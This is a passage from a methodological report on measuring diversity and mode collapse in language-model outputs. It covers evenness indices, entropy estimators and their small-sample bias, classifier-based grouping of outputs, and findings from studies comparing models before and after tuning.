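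All these answers were short and came from a single tuned model, so longer texts may well be harder. *Anchor and Check* found that 8% of 200 pairs merged by its entailment classifier clearly did not belong together. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, two people rated the quality of 100 clusters of claims, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. When people agree so little about what makes a good cluster, their labels cannot validate a method very precisely.

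### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

Grouping outputs by entailment or embeddings relies on a general idea of meaning. A developer can instead train a classifier on human judgements of which differences matter. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent, and a model that named most of its heroines Astrid would not be counted as less diverse for it, as long as its plots varied.

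The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs themselves, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human label on 79%. With only 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, and a classifier with that accuracy would misjudge about nine of them. To sort outputs into categories, the program compares each new output with a randomly chosen member of each existing category and puts it in the first category whose member matches. Two runs on the same outputs can therefore give different counts.

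*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a second classifier on the same labels and reached 78%. It also gave the task to general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, with a written instruction. These models agreed with people less often than the trained classifiers did.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, found the opposite when they told the judges which kind of difference mattered for each task. They had 11 people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or different, without this guidance, and correlated several measures with the majority label.

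| Measure | Correlation, all tasks | Short factual prompts with many right answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges told what counts as different (three models) | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Different vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

The trained classifier did worst on prompts like "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which are among the easiest for exact match. The judges' perfect scores there come from only 15 pairs. The test may also overstate the judges' accuracy, because Jain and colleagues produced some of the responses by asking GPT-4o to vary the same features they told the judges to look for. Human labels are also less reliable for creative writing, where annotators agreed 74% of the time, compared with 90% overall.

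### When the classifier errs more on base-model text

Comparing a model before and after tuning requires a classifier that works equally well on both versions' outputs. Base models often ramble or change format. Zhang and colleagues focused on models that had already been tuned, so their accuracy figure may not hold for base models' outputs.

Even if tuning left diversity unchanged, a classifier that made more errors on one model's outputs than the other's could create an apparent effect. Suppose each model produces 100 outputs, split equally among four answers, and the classifier sorts all of the tuned model's outputs correctly. The base model's text is messier, so the classifier fails to recognise 20 of its outputs and gives each its own category, leaving 20 outputs in each of the four correct categories.

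| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-category J | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of categories | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Fixed-list J, four answers plus "other" | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Tuning appears to have made the outputs more even by the first measure, but to have narrowed them by the other two. If the classifier instead merged base-model answers that were different, the score could miss a real loss of diversity. To detect such errors, an analyst can label a sample of answer pairs from each model by hand and report the rates of wrong splits and wrong merges separately for each model. A single accuracy figure for both models would hide the problem.

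### Words, tokens and answers

Some studies compute evenness within a text, using words as the categories. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave the same essay question to 240 people and 30 times to each of four ChatGPT models. Their evenness index, derived from Shannon entropy, averaged 0.97 for people, 0.98 for the two older models, and 0.99 for GPT-4.5 and o4-mini.

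The gap is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is statistically reliable because evenness hardly varied among essays by the same kind of writer. Other measures separated people from models more clearly. The score for words repeated within 20 words of each other averaged 16 to 17 for people and 5 to 9 for the models. A program trained to tell human essays from model essays relied most on that score and least on evenness.

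The models' essays were also more even, the opposite of what someone looking for mode collapse might expect. The index measures repetition within each essay, not between essays. A model that returned one essay 30 times would have the same average evenness as that essay.

The choice of linguistic unit can reverse a comparison between people and models. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analysed New York Times articles and imitations by six models from 2023. When they counted grammatical constructions, the human text had an entropy of 3.34, higher than all six models, which ranged from 3.22 to 3.28. When they counted grammatical classes of words, the human text scored 4.73 and five of the six models scored higher, up to 4.88. Dividing each entropy by the logarithm of the number of types in a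 fixed list would not change either ranking.

Odd vocabulary can also raise a score based on word counts. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, one setting of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than people on normalised entropy when asked for words associated with American cities. A topic analysis suggested that the variety came mainly from compound adjectives such as "gumboscented" and "walletemptying". The researchers had removed punctuation, so each compound could count as a new word even when it expressed a common idea.

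Researchers may also mistake token entropy for the diversity of answers. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over all the steps of a response. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared it with the entropy of final answers, using 32 responses to each question in several sets of mathematics problems. They studied models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, not preference tuning.

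| Model | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

In both models, training made the individual steps less predictable (higher token entropy) and the answers more concentrated (lower answer entropy). In three other models, both entropies fell. The two measures can also rank models differently. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

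The chain rule explains how the measures can diverge. The entropy of whole responses is the entropy of the final answers plus the average entropy of the routes to each answer. Token entropy is roughly the entropy of whole responses divided by their length, so it can rise while answers converge if the routes become more varied or the responses become shorter. Likewise, the wording of OLMo 3's stories became more varied while their meaning became less so.

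### Which differences matter for the task

Jain and colleagues argue that no single definition of difference suits every prompt. They divide prompts into eight kinds and specify which differences matter for each. In a mathematics problem, such as how many divisors 196 has, the answer should stay the same but the method may vary. In creative writing, the plot, setting or genre should vary, not just the wording.

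Ten correct solutions to the divisor problem all give the answer 9. Sorted by answer, they have an entropy of 0, which is what a user wants. If six of them use prime factors and four list the divisors, J by method is 0.97. Jain and colleagues discuss a creative prompt that asks for a metaphor involving time, and models tend to compare time to a river. Ten river metaphors, each worded differently, have a J of 1 when sorted by wording. Sorted by image, they have an entropy of 0, which is worrying for a creative prompt.

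Jain and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers see differences in the same way by giving a second group of 11 people the definition for each kind of task. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90, which suggests that people already adjust their standard to the task. The study excluded mathematics problems because the annotators lacked the background to judge them.

Earlier research found that token entropy falls during alignment training, but in preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues found that the number of usefully different responses does not necessarily fall with it. A measure that ignores the task can also count errors as diversity. On factual questions with one right answer, raising the temperature or asking for different responses produced an average of about two distinct answers in five responses, so at least one of them was wrong.

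The weakness of the approach is that somebody has to decide which differences matter, and readers can reasonably disagree. A traveller with little money may care about a destination's price, while one with small children may care about the length of the flight. An analyst who chooses the categories after seeing the outputs could also pick the ones that give the result they want.

### Does the ranking survive other schemes?

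Analysts can check whether the models' order depends on the categories by writing down several defensible category schemes before collecting any outputs, then comparing the order of J under each. Each scheme should use the same fixed list of categories for both models, so that a change in the number of observed categories cannot reverse the order.

In an invented example, a model suggests 100 trips before tuning and 100 after. Each cell shows the two counts.

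| | Beach | Mountain | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Algarve, 30 → 0 | Serra da Estrela, 2 → 0 | Lisbon, 5 → 2 |
| Greece | Crete, 20 → 2 | Mount Olympus, 3 → 0 | Athens, 5 → 0 |
| Italy | Sardinia, 20 → 34 | Dolomites, 5 → 28 | Rome, 10 → 34 |

Destination, country and type of trip are all reasonable ways to sort these suggestions.

| Scheme | Fixed-list J before tuning | Fixed-list J after tuning |
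|---|---|---|
| Destination (K = 9) | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Country (K = 3) | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Type of trip (K = 3) | 0.73 | 0.99 |

Taken together, the three schemes show that the model now suggests almost nothing outside Italy but covers beaches, mountains and cities more evenly. An analyst who used only the last scheme would report that tuning had made the model more varied. Averaging the three scores would hide both changes.

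If all the schemes had given the same order, the finding would not depend on the choice among them. It could still be wrong if they shared a classifier, because the same errors would affect every score. At least one scheme should therefore use a different method, such as hand-labelling a sample of the outputs.

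## How many outputs must be sampled?

The number depends on how many different answers the model can give. If a model spreads its answers over ten categories, about 100 outputs per prompt bring the average fixed-list J to within 0.02 of its true value. With a hundred categories, it takes more than 500. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt, which was reasonable for measuring the average distance between outputs, because that measure does not change systematically with sample size, as Yao (2026) notes in *More Is Not More*. Sixteen is often far too few for estimating entropy, which does depend on sample size in this way.

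### Why small samples understate entropy

Suppose a model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If an analyst samples two outputs, they match half the time, giving an estimated entropy of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.69. The estimate averages 0.35, half the true value, even though the observed share of heads is correct on average.

The same thing happens with any number of categories. The curve −p ln p bends downwards, so random errors in p lower its average height. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the plug-in estimate is therefore never too high on average. A Taylor expansion gives the approximate size of the shortfall. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, and the variance of an observed share is p(1 − p)/N. Half their product is −(1 − p)/(2N), the average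 error from one category. The K shares add up to 1, so the total over all categories is

average plug-in H ≈ H − (K − 1)/(2N)

in nats. Here K counts only the categories the model can actually produce. To this order, the shortfall is the same whether the shares are equal or not.

For a perfectly uniform model with K = 10 and N = 16, the formula gives a shortfall of 9/32 = 0.28 nats, so the expected fixed-list J is (2.303 − 0.281)/2.303 = 0.88, although the true value is 1. An exact calculation gives 0.86. With K = 100, the formula predicts a J of 0.33, much lower than the exact average of 0.58. Because 16 outputs can fill at most 16 categories, J cannot exceed ln 16 / ln 100 = 0.60. Wang and her co-authors' finite-sample maximum would remove that limit, but the sample would still miss most of the 100 categories.

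Setting the shortfall in J to 0.02 and solving for N gives the following sample sizes.

| Categories the model uses (K) | Outputs needed per prompt |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 98 |
| 100 | 538 |
| 1,000 | 3,616 |

These figures assume that the list contains exactly the categories the model uses, and that none is so rare that it would hardly appear in the sample. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) explains that researchers don't add more terms to the formula because the later ones contain the unknown probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the plug-in estimate becomes reliable only when N is much larger than the number of categories. If N grows only in proportion to the number of categories, the worst-case error does not shrink to zero.

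The effective number exp(H) also depends on sample size. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) drew up to 20,000 samples from uniform distributions with 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 categories. The computed exp(H) rose with sample size, and at moderate sizes it fell further short of the true value when there were more categories. They also prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score, a similarity-based effective number, never falls as the sample grows. For sets of real photographs, the score was still rising at 20,000 images.

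### Observed-category J can be too high

As Alroy pointed out, the ln S in observed-category J is also too small when the sample misses categories. If all N outputs fall in different categories, H and ln S both equal ln N, so J is 1 whatever the true distribution. This happens in 28% of sixteen-output samples from the uniform model with a hundred categories.

The error is larger when the true distribution is uneven. Suppose a model gives one stock answer half the time and otherwise picks from fifty others with equal probability, so that the true J is 0.67. Ten outputs will typically contain the stock answer five times and five different rare answers, which gives an entropy of 1.50 nats. Dividing by ln 6, for the six distinct answers in the sample, gives a J of 0.84, which is too high. Dividing by ln 51, for all the answers the model can give, gives 0.38, which is too low.

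### Equal samples with unequal errors

Drawing the same number of outputs from both models does not make their sampling errors cancel. *What and Whose Knowledge?* explains that a sample large enough to capture nearly all of a narrow model's answers may miss a long tail of rare answers from a varied one. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give any of 100 answers, and its tuned version any of four. The table compares the true values with the average estimates from 16 outputs.

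| Measure | Base, true | Base, N = 16 | Tuned, true | Tuned, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list J (K = 100) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Observed-category J | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| exp(H) | 100 | 14.5 | 4 | 3.6 |

Fixed-list J understates the loss of diversity. Its measured fall is 0.30 instead of the true 0.70, because the sample misses much more of the base model's variety than of the tuned model's. The effective number therefore appears to shrink by a factor of 4 instead of 25.

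Observed-category J has the opposite error, falling by 0.06 although both models are perfectly even. The bias is usually in this direction when the base model has many rare answers, because they seldom repeat in a small sample and so make the sample look even. An analyst could therefore report a fall in evenness that did not happen and miss the disappearance of 96 answers.

### Correcting the entropy

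To compare the corrections, suppose a sample of 16 outputs falls into nine categories with counts of 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Its plug-in entropy is 1.98 nats.

The Miller–Madow correction adds back the first-order shortfall. The true number of categories is usually unknown, so analysts commonly use the number observed, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes. With nine observed categories and N = 16, the correction adds (9 − 1)/32 = 0.25 nats, for a total of 2.23. Using the length of a fixed answer list instead can overcorrect. If a tuned model uses only two of ten listed answers, the correct addition at N = 16 is 1/32 = 0.03 nats, but the list length gives 0.28. The corrected J would then be 0.11 too high because the correction counts eight answers that the model never gives.

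Good–Turing coverage uses the singletons, the categories that appear exactly once. If many categories have appeared only once, the next output is likely to be new. The estimated coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/N

where f₁ is the number of singletons. Here it is 1 − 6/16 = 0.625, so an estimated 37.5% of the probability belongs to answers that have not appeared yet.

The Chao–Shen estimate uses this figure twice. It first multiplies each observed share by C, to leave room for the unseen categories. It then divides each category's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a category with that share would have appeared at all:

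H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ / (1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N), with qᵢ = C × the observed share

The estimator lowers the share of a category seen only once from 0.0625 to 0.039. A category with that share has a 47% chance of appearing in 16 outputs, so the estimator roughly doubles its contribution to the entropy to account for similar categories that did not appear. The estimated entropy is 2.51 nats.

Another approach is to estimate how many categories exist. *The Statistical Compass* describes how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample of his vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used. For model outputs, McCabe and colleagues call the number of possible meanings the "semantic alphabet size" and estimate it by dividing the number observed by the Good–Turing coverage, which here gives 9/0.625 = 14.4. The Chao1 estimate also uses f₂, the number of categories that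 appear exactly twice. In the form that Corre and Galy (2023) use in *Evaluation of diversity indices to estimate clonal dominance in gene therapy studies*, it is 9 + (6 × 5)/(2 × 1) = 24. The two estimates differ widely because f₂ is determined by a single pair of matching outputs.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, combine the two ideas. Their method starts from an estimate of v, the number of unseen categories, and looks for the missing probability m that is consistent with the sample:

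1. Choose a trial value of m. Scale the observed shares down by a factor of 1 − m, and divide m equally among the v unseen categories.
2. Calculate how much probability a sample of N outputs from that distribution would miss on average: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^N + m(1 − m/v)^N, where the qᵢ are the scaled shares.
3. Adjust m until the result equals m.
4. Compute the Chao–Shen formula with 1 − m in place of C.

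In the example, m is 0.29 with 5.4 unseen categories and 0.44 with 15. The entropies are 2.52 and 2.50 nats, so the large difference between the two estimates of v hardly matters here. McCabe and Huang use a more elaborate estimate of v by default, and report that their main results are not very sensitive to the choice.

| Method | H (nats) | exp(H) | H / ln 9 | H / ln 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.98 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
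| Miller–Madow | 2.23 | 9.3 | 1.01 | 0.65 |
| Chao–Shen | 2.51 | 12.3 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| SENECA, 15 unseen | 2.50 | 12.1 | 1.14 | 0.73 |

The fourth column contains values of J above 1, which are impossible. They arise because each correction allows for unseen categories in H, while the denominator, ln 9, counts only the nine observed ones. If the 9 is replaced with an estimate of the total number of categories, J depends on which estimate is used. With the Chao–Shen entropy, J is 0.94 for 14.4 categories and 0.79 for 24. With a fixed list, here of 30 categories, the denominator is known and only H needs correcting. The effective number also avoids the problem because it has no denominator.

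### How well the corrections work

Recent studies have mostly tested these methods on about ten outputs per prompt, because answers cost money to generate and sort. Ten is a very small sample, even for a model with few possible answers. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose answers have shares proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If such a model had only five possible answers, the rarest would appear less than once on average in ten outputs.

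One study compared entropy estimates from ten outputs with the entropy of a hundred outputs, for five tuned models and four sets of questions. It proposes a modified Chao–Shen estimate that measures completeness as the number of observed meanings divided by the estimated number of possible meanings. The estimated number is the larger of the Good–Turing figure and an estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another. The modified estimate had the smallest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the error was 1.79 for the plug-in estimate, 1.10 for the standard Chao–Shen estimate and 0.69 for the modified one.

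The hundred-output reference value is itself a kind of plug-in estimate, so it is probably still a little low. The correction can also overshoot when a model has nearly collapsed. On three questions, Gemma gave almost the same answer every time, but a very rare alternative appeared by chance among the first ten outputs, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value. An analyst looking for mode collapse will probably meet such cases and can check them with more samples.

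McCabe and Huang invented the distributions, so they could compare their estimates with the true values. They combined eight shapes with nine numbers of categories, from 2 to 50, to make 72 distributions. From each distribution they drew 1,000 samples of ten items. The table shows the root-mean-squared error in nats for three of the shapes. In a Zipf distribution, each category's share is proportional to 1/rank or a power of 1/rank.

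| Shape and number of categories | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 2–10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Equal shares, 20–50 | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Zipf, 1/rank, 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Zipf, 1/rank, 20–50 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Zipf, 1/rank^1.5, 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Zipf, 1/rank^1.5, 20–50 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When there were more categories than items, SENECA had the smallest error for all eight distribution shapes. Its advantage was large for equal shares but small for steep distributions, which are probably closer to a tuned model's answers. An error of 0.5 nats is still large, since it can make the effective number wrong by a factor of 1.6.

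SENECA also ranked first on 58 collections of tropical insects, which McCabe and Huang treated as complete populations and sampled 10 to 50 insects at a time. They then used the methods to detect wrong answers by five language models on six sets of questions. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimates beat the plug-in estimate but hardly differed among themselves. That task requires only that wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones, so it is a weak test of whether the entropies are accurate.

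No correction helps when every output in the sample is the same. SENECA then gives 0, the same as the plug-in estimate. If a model's most common answer has a share of 74%, ten outputs will all be that answer about 5% of the time, so ten identical outputs can't rule out a model that answers differently 26% of the time. For a hundred outputs, the share that gives the same 5% chance is 97%.

At the other extreme, when every output is different, the Good–Turing coverage is 0 and the Chao–Shen formula is undefined. Arora and colleagues avoid this by setting the number of singletons to N − 1. Sixteen different outputs then give an effective number of about 300. If two of the sixteen match, the estimate drops to about 120. The corrections reduce the average error but make individual estimates more variable.

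A failed correction may not be obvious. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied several corrections to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and cannot be negative. As the counts became sparse, Miller–Madow gave impossible values, as low as −3.2 bits. Chao–Shen and related methods also failed, but their values were not obviously wrong.

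Small corrections can still be useful for checking a conclusion. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tests whether the entropy of a model's answers falls at every step of its reasoning, using five completions per step. With five completions, the Miller–Madow correction is at most 0.4 nats, and it changes by 0.1 nats when the number of different answers changes by one. The smallest rise in entropy in the 79 chains that failed the test was 0.12 nats, so a 0.1-nat change in the correction would not reverse any of the failures. This check does not cover steps where the number of different answers changes by two or more. The correction also cannot make up for having only five completions, since even five different answers give a corrected effective number of just 7.5.

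Estimator bias can change the size of a reported effect. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the association between the grammatical gender of nouns and the adjectives that describe them. In Spanish, the association fell from 20.5% of its maximum with the plug-in estimate to 10.5% with a better one. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested.

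### Cutting samples to the same size or the same coverage

Rarefaction reduces the larger sample instead of correcting the entropy. The analyst draws a random subset of the chosen size, computes the measure, repeats this many times and averages the results. Yao used it to compare the opinions that models gave with and without a detailed persona. The models gave an average of 338 opinions per question without a persona and 204 with one. At equal sample sizes, the responses with a persona contained 13 to 61% more kinds of opinion, depending on the model.

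Comparing samples of equal size removes the advantage of a larger sample, but it leaves the unequal errors described above. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that rarefying to an equal number of tokens greatly weakened the link between word entropy and sample size, but some link remained and changed with the size chosen. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, avoid relying on one size. They collected 150 ideas per prompt, sorted them into a fixed number of clusters, and computed fixed-list J for random subsets of every size from 1 to 150.

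Cutting the samples to equal coverage makes their errors more similar. For a model with K equally likely answers, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the chance that a particular answer is still missing after N draws as (1 − 1/K)^N, so the expected coverage is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^N. Reaching 95% coverage takes 11 outputs from the tuned model, which has four answers, and 299 from the base model, which has a hundred. The average entropies at those sizes correspond to effective numbers of answers of about 3.4 and 83. Their ratio is 24, close to the true 25, whereas 16 outputs from each model gave a ratio of 4.

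The method requires a reasonably complete sample from the more varied model. Sixteen outputs from the base model cover only 15% of its probability on average. A single output from the tuned model covers 25%, so shrinking the tuned model's sample cannot bring its coverage down to the base model's. An analyst can estimate coverage from a first batch of outputs and keep sampling the more varied model until its coverage reaches a target set in advance.

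*What and Whose Knowledge?*, by Dustin Wright and colleagues, is the largest application of this approach to language models. The researchers tested 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. For each topic they used the same 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay. This produced 1.7 million responses, which another model broke down into 70 million factual claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning, then estimated coverage for each model and topic with a refinement of the Good–Turing formula:

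C = 1 − (f₁/N) × (N − 1)f₁ / ((N − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

They cut the models' samples on a topic to the lowest coverage any of them had reached, computed exp(H), and averaged it over topics.

The variety of claims rose over time in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains between generations in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Small models produced more varied claims than large ones, but every model produced less varied claims than a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged an effective 2,621 claims, while search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples often had lower coverage than the model samples and the researchers could not increase it.

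Giving the models text from search results made their claims much more varied, raising the average from about 940 to about 1,600. Topics about the United States gained more than those about many other countries. The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia for eight countries. The models reflected the English version significantly more than the local-language version for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local-language version significantly more for any of them.

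The rise over time does not show that preference tuning has stopped narrowing outputs. The study compares finished models, which differ in data and size as well as tuning, and has no checkpoints from before tuning. Its totals pool claims from 200 prompts, so they also include differences between the prompts. The coverage figures are approximate because the formula assumes that claims are independent, and claims from one response are unlikely to be.

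### Simulations in which evenness held up

Corre and Galy found J fairly robust to small samples. They study gene therapy, in which doctors insert a gene into a patient's cells. The descendants of each modified cell form a clone, and a clone that takes over can be a sign of leukaemia. Corre and Galy simulated 1,000 equally common clones, let one grow four times as fast as the rest, and drew samples of different sizes as it spread.

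Shannon entropy rose with sample size throughout. J stayed close to its value in the whole population and was slightly too high only in very small samples and late in the fast-growing clone's takeover. The Chao–Shen correction also removed most of the effect of sample size, but Chao1 estimated the number of clones correctly only while the fast-growing clone was still rare. In patient data, J was stable in those who remained healthy and dropped in those who developed leukaemia. Corre and Galy suggest treating a J below 0.5 as a warning.

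The simulation favours J because all the clones start out equally common. When a sample misses many equally common clones, H and ln S fall together, so their ratio stays near 1, the correct value. Sample estimates of J are less accurate once one clone dominates. If that clone makes up half the population and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the true J is 0.60, but a typical sample of 100 cells gives 0.67 and one of ten cells gives 0.84. J also dropped sharply only after the dominant clone had passed 50%, so it would warn of collapse late.

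Chisholm ran similar simulations for exp(H)/S on communities of 10 species with about 1,000 individuals and 100 species with about 10,000. Samples usually overstated evenness, but the estimates were fairly stable until the sample fell below about half of the community. The exception was a community of 10 species whose abundances formed two separate groups. A language model has no fixed total of outputs, but half of each simulated community was about 50 individuals per species. For ten categories, that is about 500 outputs per prompt, so these simulations offer little support for samples of 10 or 16.

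### Intervals from resampling

A sampled score also varies by chance, and most studies measure this variation with a bootstrap. The analyst draws N outputs with replacement from the original N, recomputes J, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for their pools of 150 ideas.

A bootstrap interval for entropy keeps the downward bias of the plug-in estimate and adds to it, because a resample can contain only categories in the original sample and usually misses some of them. For the 16 outputs in nine categories, the plug-in entropy is 1.98 nats, but the resamples average 1.69. Adding this drop of 0.29 back to the original figure as an estimate of the bias gives 2.27, close to the Miller–Madow result. If all the outputs are identical, every resample has an entropy of 0 and the interval has no width, which greatly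 overstates how certain the collapse is.

Resampling prompts instead estimates how much the average score would change with other prompts of the same kind. The analyst draws whole prompts with replacement, keeping both models' scores on each prompt together, and recomputes the average difference. The interval also reflects chance variation in the outputs, because each prompt's score already contains it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* resampled its 155 topics this way, and Yao resampled questions. Resampling outputs alone is enough if the conclusion concerns only the prompts in the study.

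More prompts make the interval narrower but do not reduce the bias, because the estimated entropy is too low on every prompt. With 500 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt, a model that produces each of a hundred answers with equal probability would have an average fixed-list J of 0.58 and an interval less than 0.01 wide, although the true value is 1. The number of prompts should therefore depend on how precise the average has to be, and the number of outputs per prompt should depend on how many categories the more varied model uses.

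## When does the score mislead about collapse?

J can mislead even with sensible categories and thousands of outputs. Very different sets of answers can have the same entropy, and the formula doesn't depend on what the answers are or whether they are good.

### Fewer words, more evenly used

Tuning can remove some answers while making the remaining ones more equally likely. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and thirty others 1% of the time each. After tuning, it gives only five of those answers, 20% of the time each. Its entropy is about 1.6 nats before and after, so fixed-list J barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.47, although 26 of the 31 answers have disappeared. Observed-category J rises from 0.48 to 1.

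Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found a similar pattern in real text by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output. Each run had nine rounds of sampling text from the current model and fine-tuning the model on it, and the sampling temperature varied between runs. Srivastava then sampled all the finished models with the same settings and compared their word counts with the original model's.

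The comparison used the logarithms of four Hill numbers. All four fell at low training temperatures and rose at high ones, but they switched from falling to rising at different temperatures. The table gives those temperatures and the changes at a temperature of 1.0, averaged over five runs.

| Measure | Order | Turns from loss to gain at | Change at 1.0 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy, from the share of the most common word | ∞ | 0.927 | +0.93 |
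| Collision entropy, from the chance that two random words match | 2 | 0.962 | +0.94 |
| Shannon entropy | 1 | 0.997 | +0.08 |
| Log of richness | 0 | 1.035 | −0.81 |

Between temperatures of 0.927 and 1.035, the models used fewer different words but relied less on the most common one. At 1.0, they had lost 43% of their vocabulary, while "the" had fallen from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. Srivastava estimated the turning points by interpolating between the temperatures tested, so their third decimals mean little. The turning points came in the same order in every resampling of the five runs, and also in a larger model, OLMo 2, and a German version of GPT-2.

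The paper does not report J, but a rerun of part of the experiment gives enough figures to estimate it. The texts in the rerun were 70,000 to 77,000 words long. The word counts and J values below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Training text | Different words | H (bits) | Observed-category J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not truncated | about 6,300 → 3,500 | 9.14 → 9.12 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Truncated (top-p 0.80) | about 6,300 → 440 | 9.14 → 6.50 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

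Without truncation, observed-category J rose because log S fell while H stayed almost the same. Fixed-list J would have barely changed, so neither version of the index shows the loss of nearly half the vocabulary. With truncation, the model lost 93% of its vocabulary, but observed-category J did not fall. Fixed-list J would have fallen by 29%.

This experiment used self-training rather than preference tuning, and its categories were words in long texts rather than answers to a prompt, so we cannot use it to estimate how often preference tuning has the same effect.

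A fall in richness with a rise in min-entropy does not prove that a model has deteriorated. GPT-2 showed this pattern after nine rounds at a temperature of 1.0, and it had become much worse at predicting a Jane Austen novel left out of its training. But fine-tuning on human text produced the same pattern, and the predictions improved. A sampling setting can also contribute. One Qwen model lost 59% of its vocabulary while its collision entropy rose, but when Srivastava switched off a default penalty on repeated words, collision entropy fell as well.

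The distribution of single words can also become more even while phrases become more repetitive. At a temperature of 1.0, the most common three-word phrase took up a larger share of GPT-2's text than before.

### Which answers are common

If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time before tuning and 30% of the time afterwards, J is 0.88 in both cases. Ecologists want an evenness index to satisfy the symmetry axiom, which causes this result, but for a model that gives advice, the swap may be the most important effect of tuning.

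In Parikh's comparison with people, the models' answers when asked for a country were less concentrated than the American students' answers but matched them poorly. In the human data, 66% of the students named the United States, while the 105 models named it twice in 820 answers. The models' most common answer had a share of 31%, and their other answers included Japan, France and Canada.

A J of 1 is also the wrong goal for many prompts. Suppose someone asks a model to choose between two of five options with equal probability. A model that does this perfectly has a fixed-list J of ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43. A model that spreads its answers evenly over all five options scores 1, although 60% of its answers fall outside the requested two. A model that splits its answers equally between two of the wrong options also scores 0.43.

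For questions of opinion, the goal may be for the model's distribution over answers to match that of a given group of people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this "distributional pluralism". If 90% of the group choose the same answer to a two-option question, a model that matches them has a J of 0.47. A model that answers more evenly than the group has a higher J but matches the group less closely.

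Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, measured this match directly for three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They used seven datasets with known target distributions, most of them drawn from human responses. For each model, they measured how far its probabilities for the valid answers diverged from the target, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The tuned version had the larger divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons. On a set of international opinion questions, for example, the divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma 3 12B.

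Sorensen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to tuned models putting nearly all their probability on a few answers. J would probably have fallen in these cases too, but it could not have shown whether the original spread was right. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose tuned version came closer to the target than the untuned one on an artificial task about random draws.

### Errors that count as variety

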